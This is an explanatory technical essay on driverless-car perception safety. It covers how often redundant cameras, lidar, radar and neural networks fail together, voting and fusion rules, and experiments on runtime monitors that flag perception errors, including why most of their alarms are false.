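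Vitelli and colleagues point out that writing a whole planner by hand is much harder than writing a few limits for a learned one. A fixed ban on entering the oncoming lane would stop the car from steering around the puddle, even though that is the better choice. A limit that requires enough room before the next oncoming car would allow it, and would leave the network to decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding. The argument for end-to-end learning is therefore strong against hand-written planners and crude bans, but considerably weaker against limits based on stopping distances.

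Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, which have no such layer, and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). His account is informative because few companies have had the chance to compare the two approaches on so many cars. However, Waymo did not publish the comparison, and Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with its long head start. The result may also not hold for the next generation of models.

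End-to-end developers could add a limit on stopping distance and keep the learned driver, as the CARLA experiment did with TransFuser++. Giving that limit a second source of information is more expensive. Whether engineers write the added layer by hand or train it, it can brake for a pedestrian the main network has missed only if another channel has detected her.

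## Experiments on whether redundant sensors and networks fail together

The value of redundancy depends on how often two channels miss the same pedestrian. Experiments with conventional programs, small neural networks and real driving data have all found more joint failures than would occur if channels failed independently. Developers have often assumed this independence, which would make joint failures extremely rare.

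### What independence would save

Two channels fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their individual failure probabilities. Weast gives the example of two sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours of driving. Both would fail together once in 100 million hours, so engineers could test each one to a much looser limit than the whole car has to meet. If both channels are equally good, the limit for each is the square root of the limit for the car.

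Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much independent channels would reduce their best-case estimate of 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which assumes that perception may cause one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. With two independent channels, each may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, the square root of 5 billion. By the zero-failure bound, each must cover about 261,000 kilometres without a failure. At one labelled frame every 10 metres, the two tests need 52 million frames in total, about 29,000 times fewer than the original estimate. Three independent channels would need only about 2 million.

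Mobileye has built a product strategy, True Redundancy, on this arithmetic. It uses two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, and each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. According to Mobileye, the probability that the system misses a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. The company expects to validate each subsystem with tens of thousands of hours of data, instead of the hundreds of millions it thinks a single fused system would need after every update. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But two phones usually crash for unrelated reasons, whereas a parked van can hide a child from both subsystems because they observe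 the same street.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its camera, lidar and radar channels detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same estimate. Independence is only a starting assumption, and much of the method consists of looking for influences that several channels share.

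### How correlation changes the result

The correlation coefficient r measures how far two channels' failures coincide. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the channels always fail together. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + r · p · (1 − p)

When p is small and r is much larger than p, r is roughly the chance that one channel fails when the other has failed. For channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 (p = 0.001), the formula gives:

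| Correlation r | Joint misses per million pedestrians | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7 times |

If the correlation between the two channels' failures is r = 0.6, both miss the same pedestrian about six times in 10,000, so adding the second channel cuts the failure rate by less than half. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a correlation as small as 0.01 would raise the best case from 52 million frames to about 37 billion.

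Proving that the correlation r is low enough is also very hard. To get the full saving from two channels, r has to be about as small as p. Showing this takes roughly as many labelled frames as testing the whole system directly, because the evidence about r comes from joint failures, which are as rare as whole-system failures. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about separately written aircraft programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They held that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace experiments.

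Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only approximate independence. They assume that any two of their three sensing systems fail together at most c times as often as independent systems would. If each system has probability p per hour of missing a danger, and the same probability of reporting a false one, a majority vote makes either mistake with probability at most 6·c·p² per hour. Their target is one such mistake in a billion hours. If p is one in 100,000, c can be no more than about 1.7. A correlation of 0.0001 between two systems' failures would already make c about 11. Approximate independence is therefore still a very strict condition, and they support it with physical reasoning about sensors, not measurements.

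### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers faced the same question when they proposed having several people write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Airbus, for example, used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and all 27 then went through another million.

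Six of the program versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas the individual failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if the versions failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing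 it.

A second version still made failures about 50 times rarer. On average, a single version failed about 700 times in the million tests, and two versions failed together about 13 times. If the failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together less than once on average, an improvement of almost 2,000 times.

### Neural networks trained to differ

Gottschalk and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of small image classifiers. They varied whether both networks learned from the same images, whether one had an extra layer, and whether both used the same method to set their random starting weights. Some pairs recognised handwritten letters (the EMNIST data set), and others sorted tiny colour pictures of animals and machines into ten classes (CIFAR10).

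| Training images | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | Pictures: correlation | Pictures: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

The extra layer and the starting weights made almost no difference. Training on separate images reduced the correlation, but only to just under 0.6 for letters, and also reduced accuracy.

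The networks also shared their most confident mistakes. When the researchers sorted the test images by how uncertain the networks were, the correlation was lowest in the most uncertain group, at about 0.25 for networks trained on different images. In the most confident group it was close to 1. Wrong labels in the test set may explain part of this, because two networks that read a mislabelled letter correctly would both count as wrong. The pattern is still a safety concern, because a car is least likely to slow down when both of its channels are confident.

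The researchers then penalised networks during training for repeating each other's mistakes. A mild penalty cut the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty cut the correlation to below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to 72%. In the best case, all five networks in a group were wrong on 3% of the letters, whereas five independent networks of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong.

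Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better. To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed each of five networks three-dimensional handwritten digits (3D-MNIST) from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25. The networks recognised 70% to 82% of the digits individually and 89% together, and at least one network was right for 97% of the digits. Training for independence brought no further gain. The researchers estimate that even the lowest correlation they observed would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of about ten.

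The networks in these experiments had only a few layers and made mistakes on roughly 10% to 30% of the images. Nobody knows whether the same correlations would hold for a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000. Two views of a digit also differ less from each other than a camera image does from a radar return. The experiments do show that training networks separately is not enough to make them fail independently.

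Larger differences in design may help more than one extra layer. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detection networks on images from the CARLA simulator and measured how often at least one network in a group was right about an object. One network alone scored 0.81. Pairs from the YOLO family of designs scored 0.84 to 0.85, while the best pair of unlike designs scored 0.93. Five different networks sharing one camera scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a single network using five cameras mounted side by side.

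### Camera and lidar on real streets

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same recorded scenes and noted which objects each one detected. Among 187,544 labelled objects in the nuScenes data set, the camera network missed 53.6% and the lidar network 39.8%. Independent networks would both have missed 21.3%, but in fact both missed 31.2%. For two channels with different failure rates p₁ and p₂, the correlation is

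r = (P_both − p₁ · p₂) / √(p₁ · (1 − p₁) · p₂ · (1 − p₂))

which here gives about 0.40. Their counts for different distances give the following results:

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
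| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Distance explains part of the overall correlation, because both networks detect faraway objects less reliably. Within 10 metres, where detection is most urgent, the correlation is much lower. Adding lidar at that range cuts the share of missed objects from 18.7% to 5.2%, a factor of 3.6. If the two networks' misses were independent, the share would have fallen by a factor of 6.4.

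These percentages come from research networks judged on single frames, and they include objects that were barely visible, so they don't measure how often a robotaxi misses pedestrians. An object also counted as missed if a network detected it with low confidence or placed it too far from its true position. A tracker that combines many frames would miss far fewer objects, but its remaining misses might be more correlated, because an object that stays hidden affects every frame.

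Occlusion is a shared cause of failure for cameras and lidar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera and three lidar networks on pedestrians and found that occlusion strongly affected all six, especially the camera networks. When only a child's shoulder is visible beside a van, both sensors get little data about her.

### Weather, labels and other shared causes

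Two channels can fail independently of each other in every kind of weather and still fail together far more often than their average miss rates predict. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and two in 100 in heavy rain, and 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain. Overall, each channel misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 1,000. Multiplying these averages predicts 1.2 joint misses per million encounters, but the true figure is 20, nearly all in heavy rain.

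Engineers can handle a known shared cause by testing the channels separately in each condition or by excluding the condition from the ODD. Werling and colleagues recommend including even a weak influence in the risk calculation if it affects several channels. They give the example of rain, which shortens the range at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. The calculation cannot include shared causes that nobody has identified.

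Radar is the most promising sensor for making failures less correlated in bad weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe it as largely immune to poor light and highly resilient to bad weather, while fog and rain weaken or scatter lidar pulses and degrade camera images. Radar has its own errors, such as false objects caused by reflections. Their review found comparatively little research on radar faults, and earlier studies had paid little attention to simultaneous faults. The review does not report how often cameras, lidar and radar fail together in rain or snow, so the size of radar's advantage remains uncertain.

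Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cameras and lidar fail differently in fog, because a camera misses objects while a lidar reports false ones when its pulses reflect off droplets. The car would respond to these false alarms by driving slowly, which would make any needless emergency stop less dangerous. The argument is plausible for light fog, but in thick fog the lidar also receives weaker reflections from real pedestrians and can miss the same person the camera misses.

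Shared labels can also make networks fail together, though this cause is less visible. Developers can train a camera network and a lidar network on the same labelled scenes. If the labellers never marked riders on electric scooters, both networks may learn to ignore those riders. A test with labels from the same source would not reveal the problem, because failing to detect an unlabelled rider would not count as a miss. The existing experiments do not measure this effect. Gottschalk and colleagues gave their networks different images, but the labels came from the same data set, and Cao and colleagues scored both networks against a single set of labels.

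### When the channels disagree

If the lidar channel reports a pedestrian and the camera channel doesn't, the car needs a rule for whether to brake. Suppose each channel misses one hazard in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one harmless scene in 1,000, and all these errors are independent.

| The car brakes if | Missed hazards per million | False alarms per million harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
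| Its only channel raises an alarm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two channels does | 1 | 2,000 |
| Both of two channels do | 2,000 | 1 |
| At least two of three channels do | 3 | 3 |

The reduction from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million assumes that the car brakes when either channel raises an alarm. This rule doubles the number of false alarms, and harmless scenes are far more common than hazards. A car that passes 1,000 harmless scenes a day would brake unnecessarily about twice a day. Voting among three channels keeps both missed hazards and false alarms low, but correlated errors weaken the vote too.

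The performance of redundant detectors depends heavily on the rule for combining their outputs. Nagao and Machida found that at least one of five networks was usually right, but a system still has to determine which one. Their best single network scored 0.59 on a standard detection metric. Accepting every detection from all five networks lowered the score to 0.56 because false detections accumulated, and requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.41. The best result in that series, 0.61, came from using four networks and requiring at least two to agree.

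A different rule uses one sensor to check the other. *VaLID* (2024) reports that lidar networks outperformed camera networks overall but produced many false detections, some with high confidence, so it uses camera networks to verify the lidar's detections. This reduces needless braking, but a camera network that misses a pedestrian can cancel a correct lidar detection. Some designs instead switch to a fallback when the channels disagree. *The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that channels built differently often disagree in ways that don't matter, such as placing the same car in slightly different positions, and that these differences could stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

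Many developers use sensor fusion instead of voting, with one network combining the data from all the sensors. A fused network can detect a pedestrian from a faint shape in the camera image and a few lidar points, even if neither would be enough alone. But it is a single channel, and losing one sensor can disable it. When *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all lidar points from the input of several fusion networks, the networks detected nothing, although the camera images were intact. Researchers have since designed fusion networks to cope with a failed sensor, but Possenti and colleagues note that these networks don't identify which sensor is faulty.

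Mobileye's Shashua argues that separate subsystems have another advantage. If one fails, the car can continue safely with the other, whereas a car with fused sensors must stop immediately. This helps when a lidar breaks down and the car detects the failure. But the car is then only as reliable as its one remaining channel, which may be enough to reach a safe place but not to keep driving for the rest of the day.

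### Are cameras enough?

The best-known dispute about redundancy is whether a driverless car needs lidar and radar. According to SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as unnecessary and too expensive. Cameras are cheap, and they capture colours, signs and traffic lights in high resolution. Supporters of relying on cameras also point out that people drive by sight. Leaving out lidar avoids conflicting readings from different sensor types and some of the false alarms that a second channel adds.

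Mobileye accepts part of this case, since it has built a development car that drives on cameras alone. According to SlashGear, Mobileye thinks such a car can be safer than a human driver, but not by enough for society to accept it. Waymo goes further and, after more than 200 million driverless miles, calls multiple sensor types indispensable. It values lidar for measuring distance precisely and radar for measuring speed and seeing through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's record is good evidence that its combination of sensors works, but its post contains no comparison with a camera-only version of the same car, so the record doesn't show that cameras would have been insufficient. Both companies also have commercial reasons to defend the sensors they have chosen.

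Cao and colleagues compared the sensors more directly, and their results support parts of both positions. Cameras did almost as well as lidar within 10 metres and slightly better on traffic cones. But 13.5% of all nearby objects were detected by the lidar network and missed by the camera network. Better camera networks could shrink that figure, and many of the missed objects may not have mattered for the car's path. The case for a second sensor type is strong until camera networks miss few such objects, even though the sensors' failures are too correlated for developers to multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

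## Experiments on monitors that judge when perception is wrong

When every perception channel misses the same pedestrian, no voting rule can recover her. The car could still avoid hitting her if it detected that its perception was unreliable, because it can slow down without knowing what it has missed. A monitor is meant to detect this. It only has to output yes or no, but it has no access to the correct answer. In most experiments so far, monitors have caught a large share of errors only by also raising very many false alarms.

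### What a monitor can watch

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), sorts monitors by whether they analyse a network's input, its inner activity or its output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add monitors that check the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). They illustrate the main types with three simple monitors they built for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

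Their ODD monitor applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude. It accepts an image only if, for example, the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and descending towards it at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. Engineers can verify such rules like any other simple program, but the rules cover only what the aircraft can measure. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the data contained no information about weather, so the monitor could not check that requirement.

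Out-of-distribution detection compares the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues calculated four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fitted a probability distribution to each property and marked the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. In operation, the monitor calculates the same four properties for each new image and rejects the image if any value falls in a marked range. It can reject an unusually dark picture, but it would accept a strange vehicle in ordinary light.

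Their monitor of inner activity uses the values in the network's last layer. The researchers recorded these values for each correct detection in the training images, grouped similar records, and stored the lowest and highest reading for each position in the layer within each group. These ranges define a box in a many-dimensional space for each group. The monitor raises an alarm when a new detection's values fall outside all the boxes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific test, which discards an output unless the network has activated the features that output normally depends on.

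A network's estimated uncertainty is another possible signal. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest class score is low, which fails when the network is overconfident. An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, gives a second estimate of uncertainty based on how much the networks' outputs differ. The uncertainty is small if three networks place a pedestrian at 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2 metres, and large if they place her at 8, 12 and 19 metres. But if all three fail to detect her, their outputs agree and the ensemble shows no uncertainty.

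Output monitors check for contradictions. They may compare successive frames, in which an object should not vanish or change from a bus into a cyclist, or compare sensors. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a monitor that calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking distance. It compares only objects inside the zone, checking whether a camera network and a lidar network agree on their class, distance and size. In a car park, the researchers put a box on the road with a poster of a car attached to it. The camera network classified the box as a truck and the lidar network detected no vehicle, so the monitor triggered an emergency stop when the box entered the zone.

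A monitor can also use physics to check perception, because a lidar pulse that returns from a metre above the road must have hit something. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022), from a group at Intel, describes a program that checks a detector's list of objects in this way. The program arranges the lidar points in rows and works upwards from the lowest. It treats points as road while the slope from one to the next stays below about 5 degrees, and points well above the road as obstacles unless the car could pass underneath. Two neural networks then classify the doubtful points. They can add obstacles but cannot remove any that the rules have clearly identified. If the program finds an obstacle that the detector has missed, it corrects the list.

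### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitors has concentrated on detecting unfamiliar inputs, in the belief that these are the ones a network gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this belief in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A perfect error monitor would reject an input exactly when the network's answer is wrong, whereas a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would reject it exactly when it does not come from the same distribution as the training data. The two would reject the same inputs only if the network were right about all familiar inputs and wrong about all others.

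Neither condition holds. In the experiments, an image classifier was right on 94% of ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, so it was wrong on 6% of pictures that closely resembled its training data. When the researchers doubled the brightness, it was still right on 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would discard four correct answers for every error it caught. When they quadrupled the brightness, accuracy fell to 38%, and there was no obvious point in between at which the pictures became "unfamiliar".

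Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor, using their knowledge of which test images they had taken from elsewhere or altered. They tested it with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes of object the network had never learned, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

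On the road, the share of errors missed would probably be much higher, because unfamiliar images are rarer there than in such tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half of all images are unfamiliar, a monitor that perfectly detects unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images misses about 6% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, it misses 86%, because most errors then occur on familiar images. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful, because the errors on them may be the strangest and most dangerous, but a good score at detecting them is weak evidence of how many errors a monitor will catch.

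Guérin and colleagues also found that the monitor that was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs was not always the best at detecting errors. They recommend directly testing whether monitors reject wrong answers. This requires labelled images, which are scarce for rare scenarios.

### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors in this way on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images by their strict standard of accuracy. The table gives the results as shares of all images, with the last column calculated from the others.

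| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Inner activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors. The researchers note that the three types complement each other, since the combined figure is not far below the sum of the separate ones. But the last column shows how weak the monitors were. If images had been rejected at random, 20% of those rejected would have contained an error. The ODD and input monitors did barely better than that, and only the monitor of inner activity was clearly better than chance. However, the ODD monitor is meant to reject images from outside the agreed limits, whether or not the network can process them correctly.

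The researchers then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. In the thickest fog, the input monitor caught nearly all the errors by rejecting 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of them. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor of inner activity caught only 6% of these errors, perhaps because the noise also distorted the inner values it relies on.

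Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems, though they consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare disturbances. Fog is common in some cities, and a robotaxi service there with a similar monitor would in practice have to suspend service on foggy days.

### Tests on driving data

The results on real driving data are mixed. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used nuScenes recordings to study a monitor for a lidar network that sometimes misses road users. They counted misses in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side, and the network missed at least one road user in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. The monitor reduces the activity in two of the network's layers to simple statistics, such as averages and maxima, and a small second network checks these statistics across four successive frames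 for signs of a miss.

A monitor of this kind outputs a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. When the threshold was set to catch half of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised false alarms on 24% of the frames without one. The false alarm rate rose to 50% when it caught 80% of the frames with a miss, and to 76% when it caught 95%. At that last setting, only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, little more than the 15% expected from choosing frames at random.

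Alarms based on low confidence scores did even worse. Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor reached 0.70, while an alarm based on low confidence scored 0.44. They think the confidence alarm did poorly because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, so they also contain objects the network detects with great confidence.

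Results have been better for camera networks. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, combined the activity of several layers to predict missed vehicles and people in two driving-image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K. AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across four combinations of dataset and detector, and was higher than for confidence scores in all four. At the chosen alarm levels, the monitor failed to flag 3% to 21% of the frames in which the detector missed an object. Some of the apparent false alarms came from faulty labels, as in one image where the detector had found a bicycle that the human labellers had left out.

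A monitor can also use knowledge that the detector lacks. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared a detector's inner activity with the output of DINO, a general image model trained on many unlabelled pictures. They trained two small networks to convert both into a common form, so that the results are similar when the detector finds everyone in the picture and dissimilar when it misses someone. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. With the alarm level set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that the monitor accepted. When out-of-distribution methods were used as the monitor instead, it found about 65%.

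This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed many people in the accepted images. The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 68% when the best out-of-distribution method selected the images. Across six unfamiliar styles, most of them artistic, the averages were 34% and 33%.

Buerkle and colleagues reported the best results of all. They evaluated their lidar program in a zone reaching 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side, which contained 3,046 labelled objects:

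| System | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, usual setting | 90 | 9 |
| Detector alone, more sensitive setting | 20 | 115 |
| Detector at usual setting, with monitor | 4 | 62 |

The monitor therefore achieved more than adjusting the detector could. All four remaining misses were vehicles largely hidden behind a closer vehicle that the system had detected. False detections came from low branches, roadside plants and spray behind other cars.

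This monitor has an advantage over those that watch inner activity because it examines the street itself, which also makes it a second perception channel. It still shares its lidar with the detector, so a sensor fault could disable both, and Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other sensors. They also assume that visible objects return lidar pulses, and they leave hidden objects, such as a child completely behind a van, to other methods.

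### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring is harder on the road than in these tests because dangerous errors are much rarer there. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames, which is far better than the monitors above achieved. Suppose also that the car processes 10 frames a second and makes one dangerous error in every 100,000 frames, or about one every 2.8 hours.

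In 100,000 frames, the monitor raises 0.95 real alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones. There is a false alarm every 10 seconds, and only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The general formula for the share of real alarms is

r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

where p is the share of frames with a dangerous error, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate on all other frames. When p is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on how f compares with it:

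| False-alarm rate f | Time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 seconds | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 2.8 hours | About half |

Catching more errors hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even if a monitor caught every dangerous error, only about one in a thousand of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 100,000 frames, and proving that rate would take a great deal of labelled driving data.

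The base rate of dangerous errors varies with conditions. If they are a hundred times as frequent in heavy rain, about one alarm in 12 is real at the same false-alarm rate of 1%, so acting on an alarm is more justified. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the ODD into situations, such as a rainy, windy night, and estimating a network's failure rate separately for each. They report that a single pooled rate for a pedestrian detector hid weak spots that the separate estimates revealed. Engineers could use such estimates to set different alarm levels for different conditions. But dividing the ODD more finely leaves fewer examples of each situation, and a rare scenario may not fit any of them.

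### Filtering alarms over time and by relevance

An engineer can reduce false alarms by having the car respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms on successive frames are independent, a 1% rate produces three in a row only about once in a million frames, or once in 28 hours at ten frames per second. An error that lasts three frames has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of triggering all three alarms. If one such error begins in every 100,000 frames, nine out of ten responses are to real errors. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 17 mph travels 1.5 metres.

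This calculation assumes that false alarms in successive frames are independent, which is as doubtful as the same assumption about redundant channels. Whatever causes a false alarm in one frame, such as an odd shadow, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the monitor still raises false alarms on 1% of frames, but a run of three or more now begins about every two minutes, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

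Yatbaz and colleagues' results also suggest that extra frames add limited information. When one version of their monitor had to catch 95% of the misses, extending its window from one frame to eight, a span of 3.5 seconds, reduced the false-alarm rate from 83% to 77%. This is only indirect evidence about filtering, because the monitor learned how to combine the frames rather than waiting for repeated alarms.

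Filtering by relevance is more promising. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures perception errors by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of a missed object, or how much speed it would lose because of a falsely detected one. In two sets of driving data, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. Buerkle's and Aslam's groups apply the same idea by using zones to ignore objects too far away to matter.

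A relevance filter needs the position of the suspected error. A lidar check that finds an unexplained obstacle can give its position. The monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues only estimates whether the network has missed something in the corridor ahead, so its output does not distinguish an object 5 metres away from one 45 metres away. Like RSS, relevance filters also depend on an assumed maximum running speed for a child.

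### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

It would be convenient to test a monitor once and keep the result while the driving software improves. If a monitor prevents 75% of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause, its coverage is 75%, and the crash rate of the whole car is

crash rate of the software alone × (1 − coverage)

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed that a monitor's coverage can change when the software it monitors changes. They trained an end-to-end model to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor, which they kept the same throughout, used lidar and no machine learning, and could trigger emergency braking if the car was about to hit something.

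Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor, with different routes and amounts of traffic. The researchers then replayed every trip exactly as before and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This showed whether it could have prevented that particular crash. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the results were:

| Version of the driving model | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
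|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The reversal also occurred at the other three traffic levels, though it was smaller. An engineer who had measured coverage with version 2 and assumed that it still applied to version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

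This reversal occurs only if further training adds crashes that the monitor cannot prevent. Suppose a driving model alone causes 100 crashes, and the monitor can prevent 80 of them. If training removes 70 of the preventable crashes, the monitor's coverage falls from 80% to 33%, but the car with the monitor still has 20 crashes, so it is no less safe. If training also adds five crashes that the monitor cannot prevent, the car with the monitor has 25 crashes, even though the model alone now causes 35 instead of 100.

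Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car crashed far more often than any car on public roads, and they did not repeat the training to see how often the pattern returned. Their set-up also did not allow the monitor to cause accidents, although needless braking can cause them on real roads. Even so, the result matters in practice because engineers have to test the driving software and the monitor together after each software update. This removes the saving in testing that made it attractive to measure the two separately.

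### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

The right response to an alarm depends partly on how often alarms are false. Slowing down is the mildest response. Slowing from 25 to 17 mph cuts a car's braking distance by more than half, and an occasional needless slowdown does little harm. But with a false alarm every 10 seconds, the car would hardly ever return to its normal speed.

Stopping to protect people in front of the car can endanger those behind it. Terrosi and colleagues note that rear-end collisions after hard braking have been frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* that a car on a motorway may have nowhere safe to stop immediately. An emergency stop therefore needs much stronger evidence of danger than a slowdown does.

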